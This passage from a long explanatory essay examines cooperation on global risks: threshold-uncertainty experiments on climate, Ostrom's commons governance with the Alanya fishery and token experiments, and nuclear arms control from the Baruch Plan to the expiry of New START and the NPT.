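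This result depends on who commits first. If the quitter could commit to paying nothing before the others decided, the other five would do better to pay the whole €120 themselves. Each would pay €24 and keep €16, compared with an expected €4 if the group failed. The quitter would keep its €40. Barrett lets the members move first because international law binds countries to the treaties they have joined. But a government could also commit itself to paying nothing, for example by persuading its parliament to forbid any payment.

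### Why free riding returns

Now suppose the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, with each value equally likely. If countries are on course to cut 200 units in total, a country that cuts one unit less raises the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. It saves the full cost of that unit and adds 1% of X to its expected loss.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect. If a catastrophe could cost anything from €10 to €20, a risk-neutral country treats it as costing €15, and it still loses that whole amount by falling short. Barrett gives the example of the Millennium Bug, where everyone knew when computers might fail but not how much damage would follow.

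His numerical results seem to exaggerate how suddenly coordination breaks down. In his example with 20 countries, he finds that they can coordinate on removing all the risk if X is at least 421 when the threshold is exactly 600, but that X must be at least 8,703 when the threshold is somewhere between 590 and 610. The payoffs in the model imply a much lower figure than 8,703. To reach 610, each country must cut 30.5 units. Cutting slightly less would save it 29.5 per unit, after allowing for the lost benefit, and would raise its expected loss by X/20 per unit, so it has no reason to cut less if X is at least 20 × 29.5, or 590.

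| Possible values of the threshold | Minimum X in Barrett's table | Minimum X implied by the payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 421 | 421 |
| 590–610 | 8,703 | 590 |
| 550–650 | 9,923 | 3,150 |
| 500–700 | 11,560 | 6,800 |
| 450–750 | 13,323 | 10,950 |

Coordination still becomes much harder as the range widens. If the threshold could be anywhere from 450 to 750, the 20 countries together would gain from removing all the risk once X reached about 260, but each would be tempted to free ride unless X were more than 40 times that amount.

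Fear of a terrible enough catastrophe would deter free riding even then. Weitzman showed that, under some assumptions about extreme risks, the expected gain from cutting emissions is infinite. Barrett points out that every country would then want to put its economy on a war footing, whatever the others did. No country has done this, so governments evidently do not see the risk that way.

### Testing the threshold in the laboratory

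Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested these predictions with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in 40 groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips that cost €0.10 each and up to ten that cost €1 each. Each contributed chip paid every member €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, every member lost money. Before contributing, the students proposed a group total and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

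| Threshold | Loss per student | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average group contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 | €10–20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| 100–200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Each of the two groups that missed a known threshold did so because one student gave far less than promised. Of the 20 groups with an unknown threshold, 16 contributed so little that catastrophe was certain. The other four had at most a 20% chance of escaping it, and none did. When only the threshold was unknown, groups on average proposed 166 chips and pledged 158 but contributed 77.

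The next experiment varied how much the students knew about the threshold. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the threshold lies within a range of 10 chips, one more chip reduces the buyer's expected loss by €15/10, or €1.50, so it is worth buying. If the range is 20 chips, it reduces the expected loss by only €0.75, so it is not. Buying stops being worthwhile when the range exceeds 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found that behaviour changed sharply around that value.

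| Threshold | Groups that removed all risk | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results for 150 and for 100–200 match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same groups. Even so, the three narrower ranges are a good test of the theory, because the average threshold was always 150 and only the uncertainty changed.

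The dividing line of 15.8 chips depends on the size of the loss compared with the cost of preventing it, so it cannot be used to judge how precisely scientists would need to locate a real threshold. If each student had stood to lose €150, the line would have been at 158 chips, and the theory would have predicted that groups could succeed even if the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200.

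### Whether early warning would help

Climate scientists might narrow the range as a threshold gets closer. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested the effect of this with 240 people at the University of Western Australia, in ten groups of six per condition. They used a version of Milinski's game in which players could make pledges. Some groups knew that the target was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

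| What groups knew about the target | Average contribution | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124 | 61% |

Contributions were higher with the narrow warning, but with so few groups the rise from 42% to 61% could be due to chance. To be completely safe after that warning, a group needed to contribute $132, or $22 each, and only two of the ten groups did. Many of the others aimed for about $120, which left a 50% chance of failure, when about $2 more from each member would have removed the risk.

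Hurlstone and colleagues also note that uncertainty did less harm than in the one-round experiments, where a wide range left groups with almost no chance of success. This is partly because every dollar reduced the risk here, whereas in Magdeburg the first 100 chips did not reduce it at all. The 42% success rate with a target of $0–240 makes cooperation look much weaker than it was, because free riding was not the main cause of the failures. Removing all the risk would have cost the players everything they had, and the best total for a risk-neutral group was about $107, only slightly more than the $101 that groups paid.

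A real warning might come too late to be useful. Some systems recover more slowly from disturbances as they approach a tipping point, and scientists can look for this slowing. But Barrett cautions that the method can miss a threshold or detect one that isn't there, and that it works only when the threshold is already close. By then, countries would have to cut emissions very quickly, at great cost. One estimate he cites puts the threshold for losing the large polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and the air already contains more than 350. For other dangers, such as advanced AI, experts disagree about which threshold matters and where it lies.

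### Pledges and peer pressure

If countries cannot find the threshold, they might still shame each other into doing more. The Paris Agreement relies partly on this, since countries review one another's progress towards their pledges. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested the idea with 195 students, who played a game with an unknown threshold in groups of five. In some groups the students graded one another from 1 to 6, after making pledges, halfway through contributing or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

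Grading raised the groups' targets and pledges more than their contributions. Grading at the end had the largest effect. Contributions were then 19% higher than without grading, and the average risk of catastrophe was 62% instead of 84%. Even that difference in contributions fell just short of statistical significance. A few free riders did a lot of damage, partly because other students gave less after seeing how little the free riders had contributed.

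Financial penalties may not help if countries set their own targets. In *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025) had 371 participants in Singapore play a game in groups of three. Producing more earned a player more money but raised everyone's risk of a disaster that would wipe out that round's earnings. The risk rose smoothly, with no known threshold to stay below. Self-interested players would have produced enough to make the risk 60%, while the level that maximised their combined earnings would have made it 33%.

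Some groups could make pledges, some also faced automatic fines for exceeding them, and in some, players rated one another for a reputation prize. None of these measures reduced production. Most players joined the agreements and kept their pledges, but they had pledged too little. In Magdeburg, students had promised a lot and failed to deliver it. Fines for breaking promises address that failure, but they don't give players a reason to promise more.

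### From students to states

Unlike a student with a few euros at stake, a government answers to voters and industries that disagree about what the country should do. The political scientist Jessica Green argues in Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* that lobbying by fossil fuel companies has held back climate policy more than free riding between countries has. If she is right, even a known threshold might not be enough to hold a treaty together, because companies that stood to lose from emission cuts would still fight them. But a treaty can change what companies want. Stephen Andersen, who worked on ozone at the US Environmental Protection Agency, told Inside Climate News that industry opposed the Montreal Protocol until countries signed it, then quickly found more alternatives to CFCs than it had expected.

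Countries also differ in ways that Barrett's model leaves out. In the example with 20 countries and a known threshold of 600, suppose one country would lose only 300 in a catastrophe. It would rather cut 1 unit than 30, so the other 19 would have to cut about 31.5 each. They would do so if each stood to lose at least 466. If each stood to lose 1,000, they could make up for seven such countries but not eight. A known threshold can hold a treaty together despite some free riding if enough countries have a great deal to lose.

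Inequality makes it harder to agree on who should do more, but communication can help. In a 2011 experiment that Hurlstone and colleagues describe, the software made three players in each group of six pay the maximum for three rounds while the other three paid nothing. In later rounds, the players who had paid nothing still contributed much less than the others. When players could announce what they intended to give, richer players promised to make up the difference, poorer ones trusted them, and the groups, which knew exactly how much they had to raise, were much more likely to avoid catastrophe.

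## Commons governed without a central ruler, and how far the lesson reaches

Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied people who agreed on rules for sharing a fishery, forest or irrigation canal. Some of their arrangements lasted for centuries. They are good evidence that people can solve a cooperation problem without a ruler stepping in, although nearly all the people she studied lived under one.

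### The tragedy of the commons

In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin asked readers of *Science* to imagine a pasture open to everyone. A herder who adds a cow keeps the whole profit, while all the herders share the damage from overgrazing. Suppose there are ten herders, and each extra cow earns its owner 10 but does 20 in damage. The owner bears only 2 of the damage and so gains 8, although the ten herders together lose 10. So each herder keeps adding cows until the pasture is ruined. Hardin saw two remedies, private ownership and "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". The political scientist William Ophuls put the choice more starkly in a 1973 essay, "Leviathan or Oblivion". Leviathan was Hobbes's name for an all-powerful sovereign.

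Economists call the pasture a common-pool resource. As with a public good, it is hard to keep anyone out, but whatever one user takes is gone for the others. *The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, 2002) counts the global atmosphere, ocean fisheries and forests among such resources. Restraint in using a common-pool resource is a public good, so Hardin's herders face the same problem as countries negotiating over emissions.

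Ostrom (1998) argued in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* that users sometimes ruin a commons, but not inevitably. She also doubted that governments would do better. Many developing countries nationalised their land and water in the 1950s and 1960s, which cancelled the rules that villagers had made for themselves. The governments had too little money and too few staff to guard these resources, so in practice anyone could use them. In a study of more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal, fields watered by farmers' crude dams of mud, rock and sticks were more productive than those watered by the concrete and iron works of national agencies. Farmers may organise themselves mostly where irrigation is easy, which would bias the comparison. Even so, the finding counts against assuming that a central authority will outperform the people it replaces.

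Hardin later conceded that he should have written about the "unmanaged" commons.

### How the fishers of Alanya shared the sea

In the early 1970s about 100 fishers worked off Alanya, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast, and disputes over the best spots sometimes turned violent. Members of the local fishing cooperative spent more than a decade trying out rules. Ostrom described the result in her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, drawing on fieldwork by the ecologist Fikret Berkes.

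Each September the fishers listed every licence holder and every usable spot. They spaced the spots so that a net at one would not block fish from reaching the next, then drew lots for starting places. From September to January each boat moved one spot east every day, and from January to May it moved one spot west. The fish migrated along the coast, so the rotation gave every boat a fair chance at them.

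The system needed almost no policing. A fisher whose turn had come at a good spot would be there early and notice an intruder at once. Nobody had much reason to steal a bad spot. The fishers settled the few disputes among themselves, usually in the coffeehouse.

Farmers around Valencia, in Spain, find cheating harder to detect, because a neighbour can open a sluice at night. They employ guards, and for centuries a court of elected farmers has met on Thursdays outside the cathedral to hear complaints and impose fines. Ostrom cites medieval records from nearby Castellón, where the fines were usually small. The records for 1443 show about 200 thefts of water against an estimated 25,000 opportunities, a rate of 0.8%. The true rate was presumably higher, since the guards can't have caught everyone.

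From cases like these, and from others that had failed, Ostrom drew eight design principles that long-lasting systems tend to share.

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it begins and ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more contribute more.
3. Most people bound by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
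5. Penalties start small and rise with serious or repeated offences.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside governments let users make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, users organise in layers, from the single canal up to the whole river.

### Covenants with and without a sword

Hobbes had written that covenants without the sword are only words. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested this with covenants alone, swords alone and both together. Eight students received tokens in each round and divided them between two markets. One paid a fixed 5 cents a token. The other stood for the fishery, and each token in it paid

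23 − X/4 cents,

where X was the number of tokens the whole group had put in.

The group did best with 36 tokens in the second market. Each token then paid 14 cents, 9 more than in the first market, for a total gain of $3.24. But students who cared only about money would keep adding tokens until they reached the equilibrium of 8 each, or 64 in all. At that point each token paid 7 cents and the gain was $1.28, about 40% of the maximum. With 72 tokens the gain disappeared. Some students had 10 tokens a round and others had 25, and the larger allotment made overuse easier. The table gives the share of the possible gain that groups achieved, as Ostrom (1999) summarised it.

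| What students could do | 10 tokens each | 25 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine each other | 37% | −3% |
| Talk before every round | nearly 100% | 62% |
| Fine each other, without talking | not tested | 39% |
| Talk once, then fine each other | not tested | 85% |

Students with 10 tokens broke the agreements they reached by talking in only 19 of 368 decisions, or 5%. Talking should have made no difference, because a promise does not change the payoffs and the students chose anonymously. They could see from the total that somebody had cheated, but not who. Complaints such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" were often enough to bring the culprit back into line.

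Fines without talk achieved much less. A student paid between 5 and 20 cents to take between 10 and 80 cents from another, and these fees and fines wiped out the gain. Some students who had been fined retaliated against people who had taken little from the pool, guessing that those people had fined them. Even the 85% falls to 69% after subtracting fees and fines, which is not far above what groups with 25 tokens got by talking before every round.

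Six more groups, all experienced players, could decide whether to have fines and how large to make them. Four groups chose fines and reached 93%, with 4% of decisions breaking the agreement. The other two reached 56%, with 42% of decisions breaking it. The difference is large, but there were only six groups and they made the choice themselves, so the groups that agreed on fines may have been the ones that already got along.

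*Learning from regulatory failure* (DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test with 72 groups of four American students. The students gathered tokens on a screen, where new tokens grew next to old ones. A group that waited could collect about 548 tokens in four minutes, while a group that rushed typically got about 232. A student could give up one token to take two from another student.

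Groups collected about 210 tokens before they could talk, whether or not they had penalties. Once they could talk, the median rose to 378. Only about a third of the groups set up a system for using the penalties, and 54% decided against using them. Groups with a system collected a median of 397.5 tokens, after subtracting the cost of penalties, compared with 357.7 for the rest. The best results came from groups whose members agreed to punish a cheater jointly, which cost each member less and made revenge harder.

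These groups had also chosen whether to enforce, so the gap of 40 tokens may not all be due to enforcement. But the researchers randomly selected half the groups and advised them to discuss why they might use penalties and to hear both sides after using one. About half of the advised groups set up enforcement, compared with 14% of the others, and they collected more (398 against 348). This evidence suggests that talking accounts for most of the improvement and that penalties add a little, provided that people have agreed what the penalties are for.

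The students in Magdeburg who faced an unknown climate threshold also made promises, but broke most of them. However, they exchanged written proposals and played only one round, while Ostrom's students met face to face repeatedly. Governments also meet repeatedly, but a minister who is rebuked abroad may win votes at home as a result.

### Many centres of decision

Ostrom favoured polycentric governance, in which many bodies make decisions at several levels and none commands all the others. Local users know the resource and can try different rules. Larger bodies can settle disputes between communities, pay for science, check how local systems are performing and regulate resources too big for any one community to manage.

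Ostrom's case for this rests partly on her view that every policy is an experiment that might fail. Lobsters live along the Atlantic coast from Newfoundland to the Carolinas, and federal officials wanted uniform rules for the American part. A mistake in those rules would affect that whole stretch of coast. If each harbour sets its own rules, some will fail, but other harbours can see which ones worked.

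In 2010 she applied the argument to climate change. She thought people were waiting for a global treaty when cities, firms and households could already cut emissions for reasons of their own, such as cleaner air or lower fuel bills. This could matter in Barrett's simplest treaty model, where contributing costs a country 5 and returns 2. A country that gains another 4 from cleaner air at home contributes without any treaty, but one that gains only 1 still loses 2 by contributing, so it free rides.

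Ostrom acknowledged that free riding would persist and that factories might move to places with weaker rules. Local efforts have since multiplied and may have helped slow the growth of emissions, but emissions are still near their record. Polycentric action achieves the cuts that pay for themselves locally but leaves the expensive ones, which treaties have always struggled to secure.

### From a fishing ground to the planet

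The fishers of Alanya left a copy of their list each year with the mayor and the local gendarmes. National law gave cooperatives some authority over local arrangements, and a fisher who attacked a rival could be arrested. The fishers ran the fishery with the state's backing. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett (2000) identifies this backing as what separates local commons from international ones, since countries have no third party they can call on to enforce a bargain.

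Countries can sometimes avoid the difficulty by shrinking the commons. Iceland claimed the fishing out to 4 miles from its coast in 1952, 12 in 1958, 50 in 1972 and 200 in 1975. Other states objected, and Britain sent warships, but the 200-mile limit eventually became international law and put most of the world's commercial fisheries under national control. Iceland could then keep foreign boats out and manage its cod better. This doesn't work for fish that cross the limit, or for the atmosphere, because no country can close off a share of it.

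A defender of Ostrom can reply that recognition is much weaker than enforcement. The gendarmes held a list, while the fishers watched each other and did most of the punishing. There are also only about 200 states, roughly twice the number of fishers in Alanya, and for many dangers only a handful matter. States have dealt with each other for generations and can't move away. And if every policy is an experiment, a world government would try each one on everybody at once.

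*Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) lists reasons why the lessons Ostrom drew from local commons may not carry over to global problems. One is that we have only one globe to experiment with, whereas people who ruined a pasture could once move on to another. Another is that treaties need the consent of every state they bind, so a state that profits from the present arrangement can hold out.

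Another difficulty is that Ostrom's successes all tolerate some cheating. She wrote that no amount of monitoring and punishment reduces the temptation to zero. In her best groups with 10 tokens, students broke 5% of their promises and still collected nearly all of the possible gain, because it was an aggregate-effort good, which depends on the group's total restraint. With a weakest-link good, a single broken promise could have ruined everyone. If each student independently kept each promise 95% of the time, the chance of all eight doing so would be 66% in one round and less than 2% over ten.

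Several of the design principles still hold at world scale. States write their own rules, already organise in layers, and can watch one another where the activity is too large to hide. Small first penalties also suit damage that builds up slowly. China closed its illegal CFC-11 plants without facing a trade penalty, and the ozone layer suffered little damage in the meantime. But a warning for a first offence makes no sense if that offence is a nuclear attack or the release of an engineered virus.

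Local commons such as Alanya's do not meet the first condition for requiring a world sovereign. Many also fail the third, since governments that took over forests and fisheries often managed them worse. Global commons that decline slowly and visibly may also not meet the first condition, but only if states care enough about their standing with one another to keep agreements without gendarmes to enforce them.

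## Nuclear weapons: the failed plan for central control and the treaties that followed

A country that secretly kept atomic bombs after its rivals had given theirs up could dictate terms to all of them, whereas a fisher in Alanya who took someone else's turn deprived a neighbour of one day's catch. In 1946 governments therefore discussed having an international authority own the materials for making bombs, a much stronger arrangement than any fishery has needed. The plan failed, and states have since relied on threats of retaliation and on a set of treaties, some of which have now lapsed.

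### An authority that would own the uranium

The UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 to draft a plan for controlling nuclear weapons. The diplomat Dean Acheson chaired a US committee on the same question, and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, led its expert advisers. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, started from the technical problem that civilian nuclear plants can also make material for bombs. A reactor that makes electricity also makes plutonium, and a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can enrich it further for a bomb. If countries ran such plants themselves, inspectors would have to prove that none of the output had been diverted to weapons.

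The advisers wanted to take the dangerous stages of nuclear work away from governments. An Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make bomb material, while countries kept safer activities such as medical research. Any secret enrichment plant would break the rules, so an inspector who found one would not need to work out what it was for. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries, so a government that seized the ones on its territory would know that others could do the same. Acheson's committee thought this much better than an agency with "merely police-like powers".

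The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. He added penalties for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Controls would come in stages, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Even that promise was not firm. State Department records of the delegation's talks show that the Americans had not decided whether the world should have any atomic bombs, because they did not know how anyone would deal with a violator if none existed. One admiral worried that the public already thought the United States had agreed to destroy its bombs.

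### Why each side refused

Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign inspectors, stop its own bomb project and accept punishment it could not veto, while the United States still had bombs. Western officials would probably have run the Authority. Craig adds that the Americans knew about the Soviet project, and Stalin knew that they knew, so signing would have exposed his country to punishment at once.

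Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months, and the Security Council would oversee controls, with its permanent members keeping their veto. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy. According to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

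The United States would not disarm first, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that it refused to give up the bomb without adequate controls. American troops were going home while Soviet troops stayed in eastern Europe, and news of Soviet atomic spying had broken in February 1946.

American military planners had expressed doubts before either plan existed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Guidance as to the Military Implications of a United Nations Commission*, a staff report from January 1946, called guaranteed control "virtually impossible" while countries kept their full sovereignty. It warned that no inspection system would catch everything and that "ninety-nine percent effectiveness is no guarantee". The planners compared atomic inspection with narcotics control, which had been fairly successful even though anyone willing to pay could still buy drugs, and judged that the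 same leakage of bomb material would be unacceptable. They thought the final solution was a world state, but that it was out of reach for the time being.

They also considered halfway measures. The Security Council could hold the only stock of bombs, but it had no territory to keep them on, and the host country might seize them. The United States could act as trustee for everyone, but the Soviet Union was unlikely to agree. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, later advised Baruch to seek a more limited agreement. Leahy thought the only practical option was to outlaw the use of atomic bombs in war unless a majority authorised it.

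Accounts of the final vote differ. Craig places it in the Security Council, and Atomic Archive dates it to 31 December 1946. But the Australian delegation to the United Nations cabled home on 30 December that the Atomic Energy Commission had approved the report that day by 10 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss reported the same result in the next morning's *New York Herald Tribune* (*U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, 1946) and called the document the Commission's first report to the Security Council. Ten days earlier the Commission had approved the plan in principle, also by 10 to 0. Only Poland abstained that time, because Gromyko had withdrawn from the discussion, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for U.S. Atomic Control Approved* (1946).

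The Soviet Union vetoed the plan in the Security Council in June 1948, but the U.S. Department of Energy's *International Control* calls it a dead letter by early 1947. The United States kept making bombs throughout the talks, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. The Joint Chiefs' planners had expected a great power starting from scratch to need five to seven years to build a bomb with help from abroad in getting equipment, and fifteen to twenty without it.

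### How good inspection has to be

Suppose a country that cheats on an agreement gains G if nobody notices and loses L if somebody does. If p is the chance of detection, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. Restraint holds only if that is less than zero, which means

p > G/(G + L).

| Gain from undetected cheating | Chance of detection must exceed |
|---|---|
| G = L | 50% |
| G = 4L | 80% |
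| G = 99L | 99% |

The Joint Chiefs' worry fits the last row. In 1946 a country with the only atomic bombs might have hoped to dominate the world, so the gain from cheating, G, was enormous. The penalty, L, was doubtful, because punishing a great power could mean another world war, and the other countries might decide against it. If the penalty had been as large as the gain, a system that caught 99% of cheats would have been far better than necessary.

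A country deciding whether to disarm also has to allow for a rival that cheats even when cheating is a bad bet. Suppose the country values disarmament at 1 and would lose 1,000 if the rival ended up with the only bombs. With 99% detection, a rival that was certain to cheat would succeed 1% of the time, for an expected loss of 10. The country should then sign only if it thinks the rival is less than 10% likely to try.

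Detection also has to come early enough to prevent breakout, in which a country rushes to acquire a forbidden capability before others can respond. If inspectors have a 20% chance each month of noticing a secret programme, and a bomb takes 12 months to build, their chance of noticing in time is 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%. A country that already has most of the material might need only two months, which would cut the chance to 36%. That is too low even when G equals L. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report's plan to take mines and plants away from governments would have made breakout slower as well as easier to detect.

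### Deterrence in place of an enforcer

The planners of January 1946 also thought that a threat of retaliation might be easier to arrange than reliable inspection, and they wanted every country to treat a violation as an act of war. Something close to this replaced the Baruch Plan. Countries never made the threat collectively, but each superpower built enough weapons to strike back after a surprise attack, so neither needed a court or an international army to punish the other.

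The inequality for cheating also applies to attacking, with the chance of retaliation replacing the chance of detection. If an attack would gain a country 1 without retaliation and cost it 99 with retaliation, the attack is not worthwhile once the chance of retaliation exceeds 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. Although nuclear weapons made the reward for cheating on disarmament very large, they made the penalty for attacking a nuclear power even larger.

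Deterrence also makes small violations less important. Ten hidden bombs would give a country a monopoly if nobody else had any, but ten more make almost no difference when two countries have 1,550 each, because the other side could still destroy the cheater's cities. Inspectors therefore need far less certainty to police a limit on large arsenals than to police abolition.

But a threat of retaliation can deter only a government that is deciding whether to attack. It cannot prevent false alarms, and it makes them more dangerous, since leaders who believe missiles are on the way may launch their own before they lose them. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought fear of nuclear war would keep the peace even if many more states had nuclear weapons. Craig concluded that the danger called for a world state, as did Hans Morgenthau around 1960.

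### What outsiders can see

States found it easiest to ban what they could detect from outside. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where other countries could pick up fallout or other signals from far away. It left out underground tests, which were harder to tell from earthquakes. The United States had wanted seven on-site inspections a year to check suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

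The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans underground explosions too. It has never taken effect because 44 named countries must ratify it first, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's network of seismic, sound and radiation sensors operates anyway, and it detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017. From 1999 to 2025, North Korea was the only country known to have carried out a nuclear explosion.

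That restraint may depend on everyone believing that the others are keeping to it. In October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the United States to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Gulf News' *Trump hails lowered 10% tariff, rare earth deal with Xi* noted that it was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions, which the United States last carried out in 1992, or tests of missiles that can carry warheads.

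In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on limits that each could check with its own satellites. Missile silos are hard to hide, but satellite images don't show how many warheads a missile carries. A 1987 treaty eliminated the two countries' intermediate-range missiles and introduced extensive on-site inspections, which later treaties extended to long-range weapons.

Such inspections check only a sample of the weapons. Suppose a country has 100 missiles and secretly puts extra warheads on some of them, and inspectors open ten at random. They have a 10% chance of finding a violation if one missile carries extra warheads, 67% if ten do and 98% if thirty do. They would probably miss a small violation and catch a large one, which is good enough when only a large one would threaten the other side.

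### The end of New START

The last of these treaties, New START, took effect in 2011. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers each, according to The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). In 2023 Russia stopped allowing inspections and halted the required data exchanges, although both countries said they were still keeping to the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

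Vladimir Putin had offered to keep New START's main limits in place temporarily, but Trump preferred to seek a new treaty that included China. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes an American official who called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate". China has about 600 warheads, compared with roughly 4,000 each for the United States and Russia, and refuses to join until those two make substantial cuts. Russia says any wider treaty should also cover Britain and France.

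A limit for two countries is harder to keep when a third country's arsenal is growing. The Pentagon expects China to have 1,000 warheads by 2030. If American planners want to match Russia and China together, 1,550 deployed warheads may seem too few. But if the United States deploys more, Russia has a reason to do the same, and China has even less reason to accept a limit.

In February, Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. By August the two governments were not talking about it, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), and a source told the newspaper that Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

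On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* confirms that New START has no agreed successor.

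New START's expiry does not make a deliberate attack more attractive, because the threat of retaliation never depended on the treaty. But each side now has to estimate the other's deployed warheads without inspectors, and military planners tend to assume a high number when they are unsure.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. They also accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. In return they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament.

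The IAEA's inspection system is close to the one that Acheson's committee thought inadequate. Governments own the enrichment plants and reactors. The IAEA checks their accounts of nuclear material, installs cameras and takes samples. It can report violators to the Security Council but cannot punish them itself.

That is enough for many countries, because they face a coordination problem. Two neighbours may each prefer that neither has a bomb, but want one if the other gets one. Inspectors can reassure each that the other is not building one.

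A country that feels threatened by a nuclear power has a stronger motive to build its own bomb, but an alliance can weaken that motive. The United States has promised to defend Japan, South Korea and its NATO allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. If an ally would gain 4 from having its own bomb but lose 1 if caught building it, the chance of detection would have to be above 80% to deter it. If the American guarantee reduces the gain to 1, a chance above 50% is enough. An ally caught cheating might also lose the guarantee, which increases its potential loss. In the 1970s the United States used this kind of leverage to press South Korea and Taiwan to abandon weapons programmes. The guarantee deters allies from building bombs only while they believe that the United States would risk its own cities to defend them.

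In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine have them: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. They had 12,241 warheads between them in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

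The treaty doesn't explain the whole difference. Kennedy was describing a danger he hoped to avert, and some of the countries he had in mind may never have wanted a bomb. If so, their signatures changed as little as those on the Helsinki Protocol on sulphur. India, Israel and Pakistan did want nuclear weapons, and they never joined. South Korea and Taiwan are better evidence that restraint can be enforced, since both had started work on a bomb and stopped, but stopping them took pressure from a powerful ally as well as a treaty.

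### North Korea and Iran

In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. North Korea threatened to leave the NPT, agreed in 1994 to freeze its programme in exchange for fuel and reactors, left the treaty in 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006. Article X of the treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea is the only country to have used it, according to Profil's *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении* (2026).

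The inspectors had done their job, but nobody found a punishment that was both severe enough and safe to carry out. North Korea could have responded to an attack by shelling Seoul, and China would not back sanctions harsh enough to bring down the North Korean government. Better inspection could not have made up for this. In the inequality, the required chance of detection approaches 100% as L approaches zero, so even perfect inspectors would not deter a country that expected no penalty.

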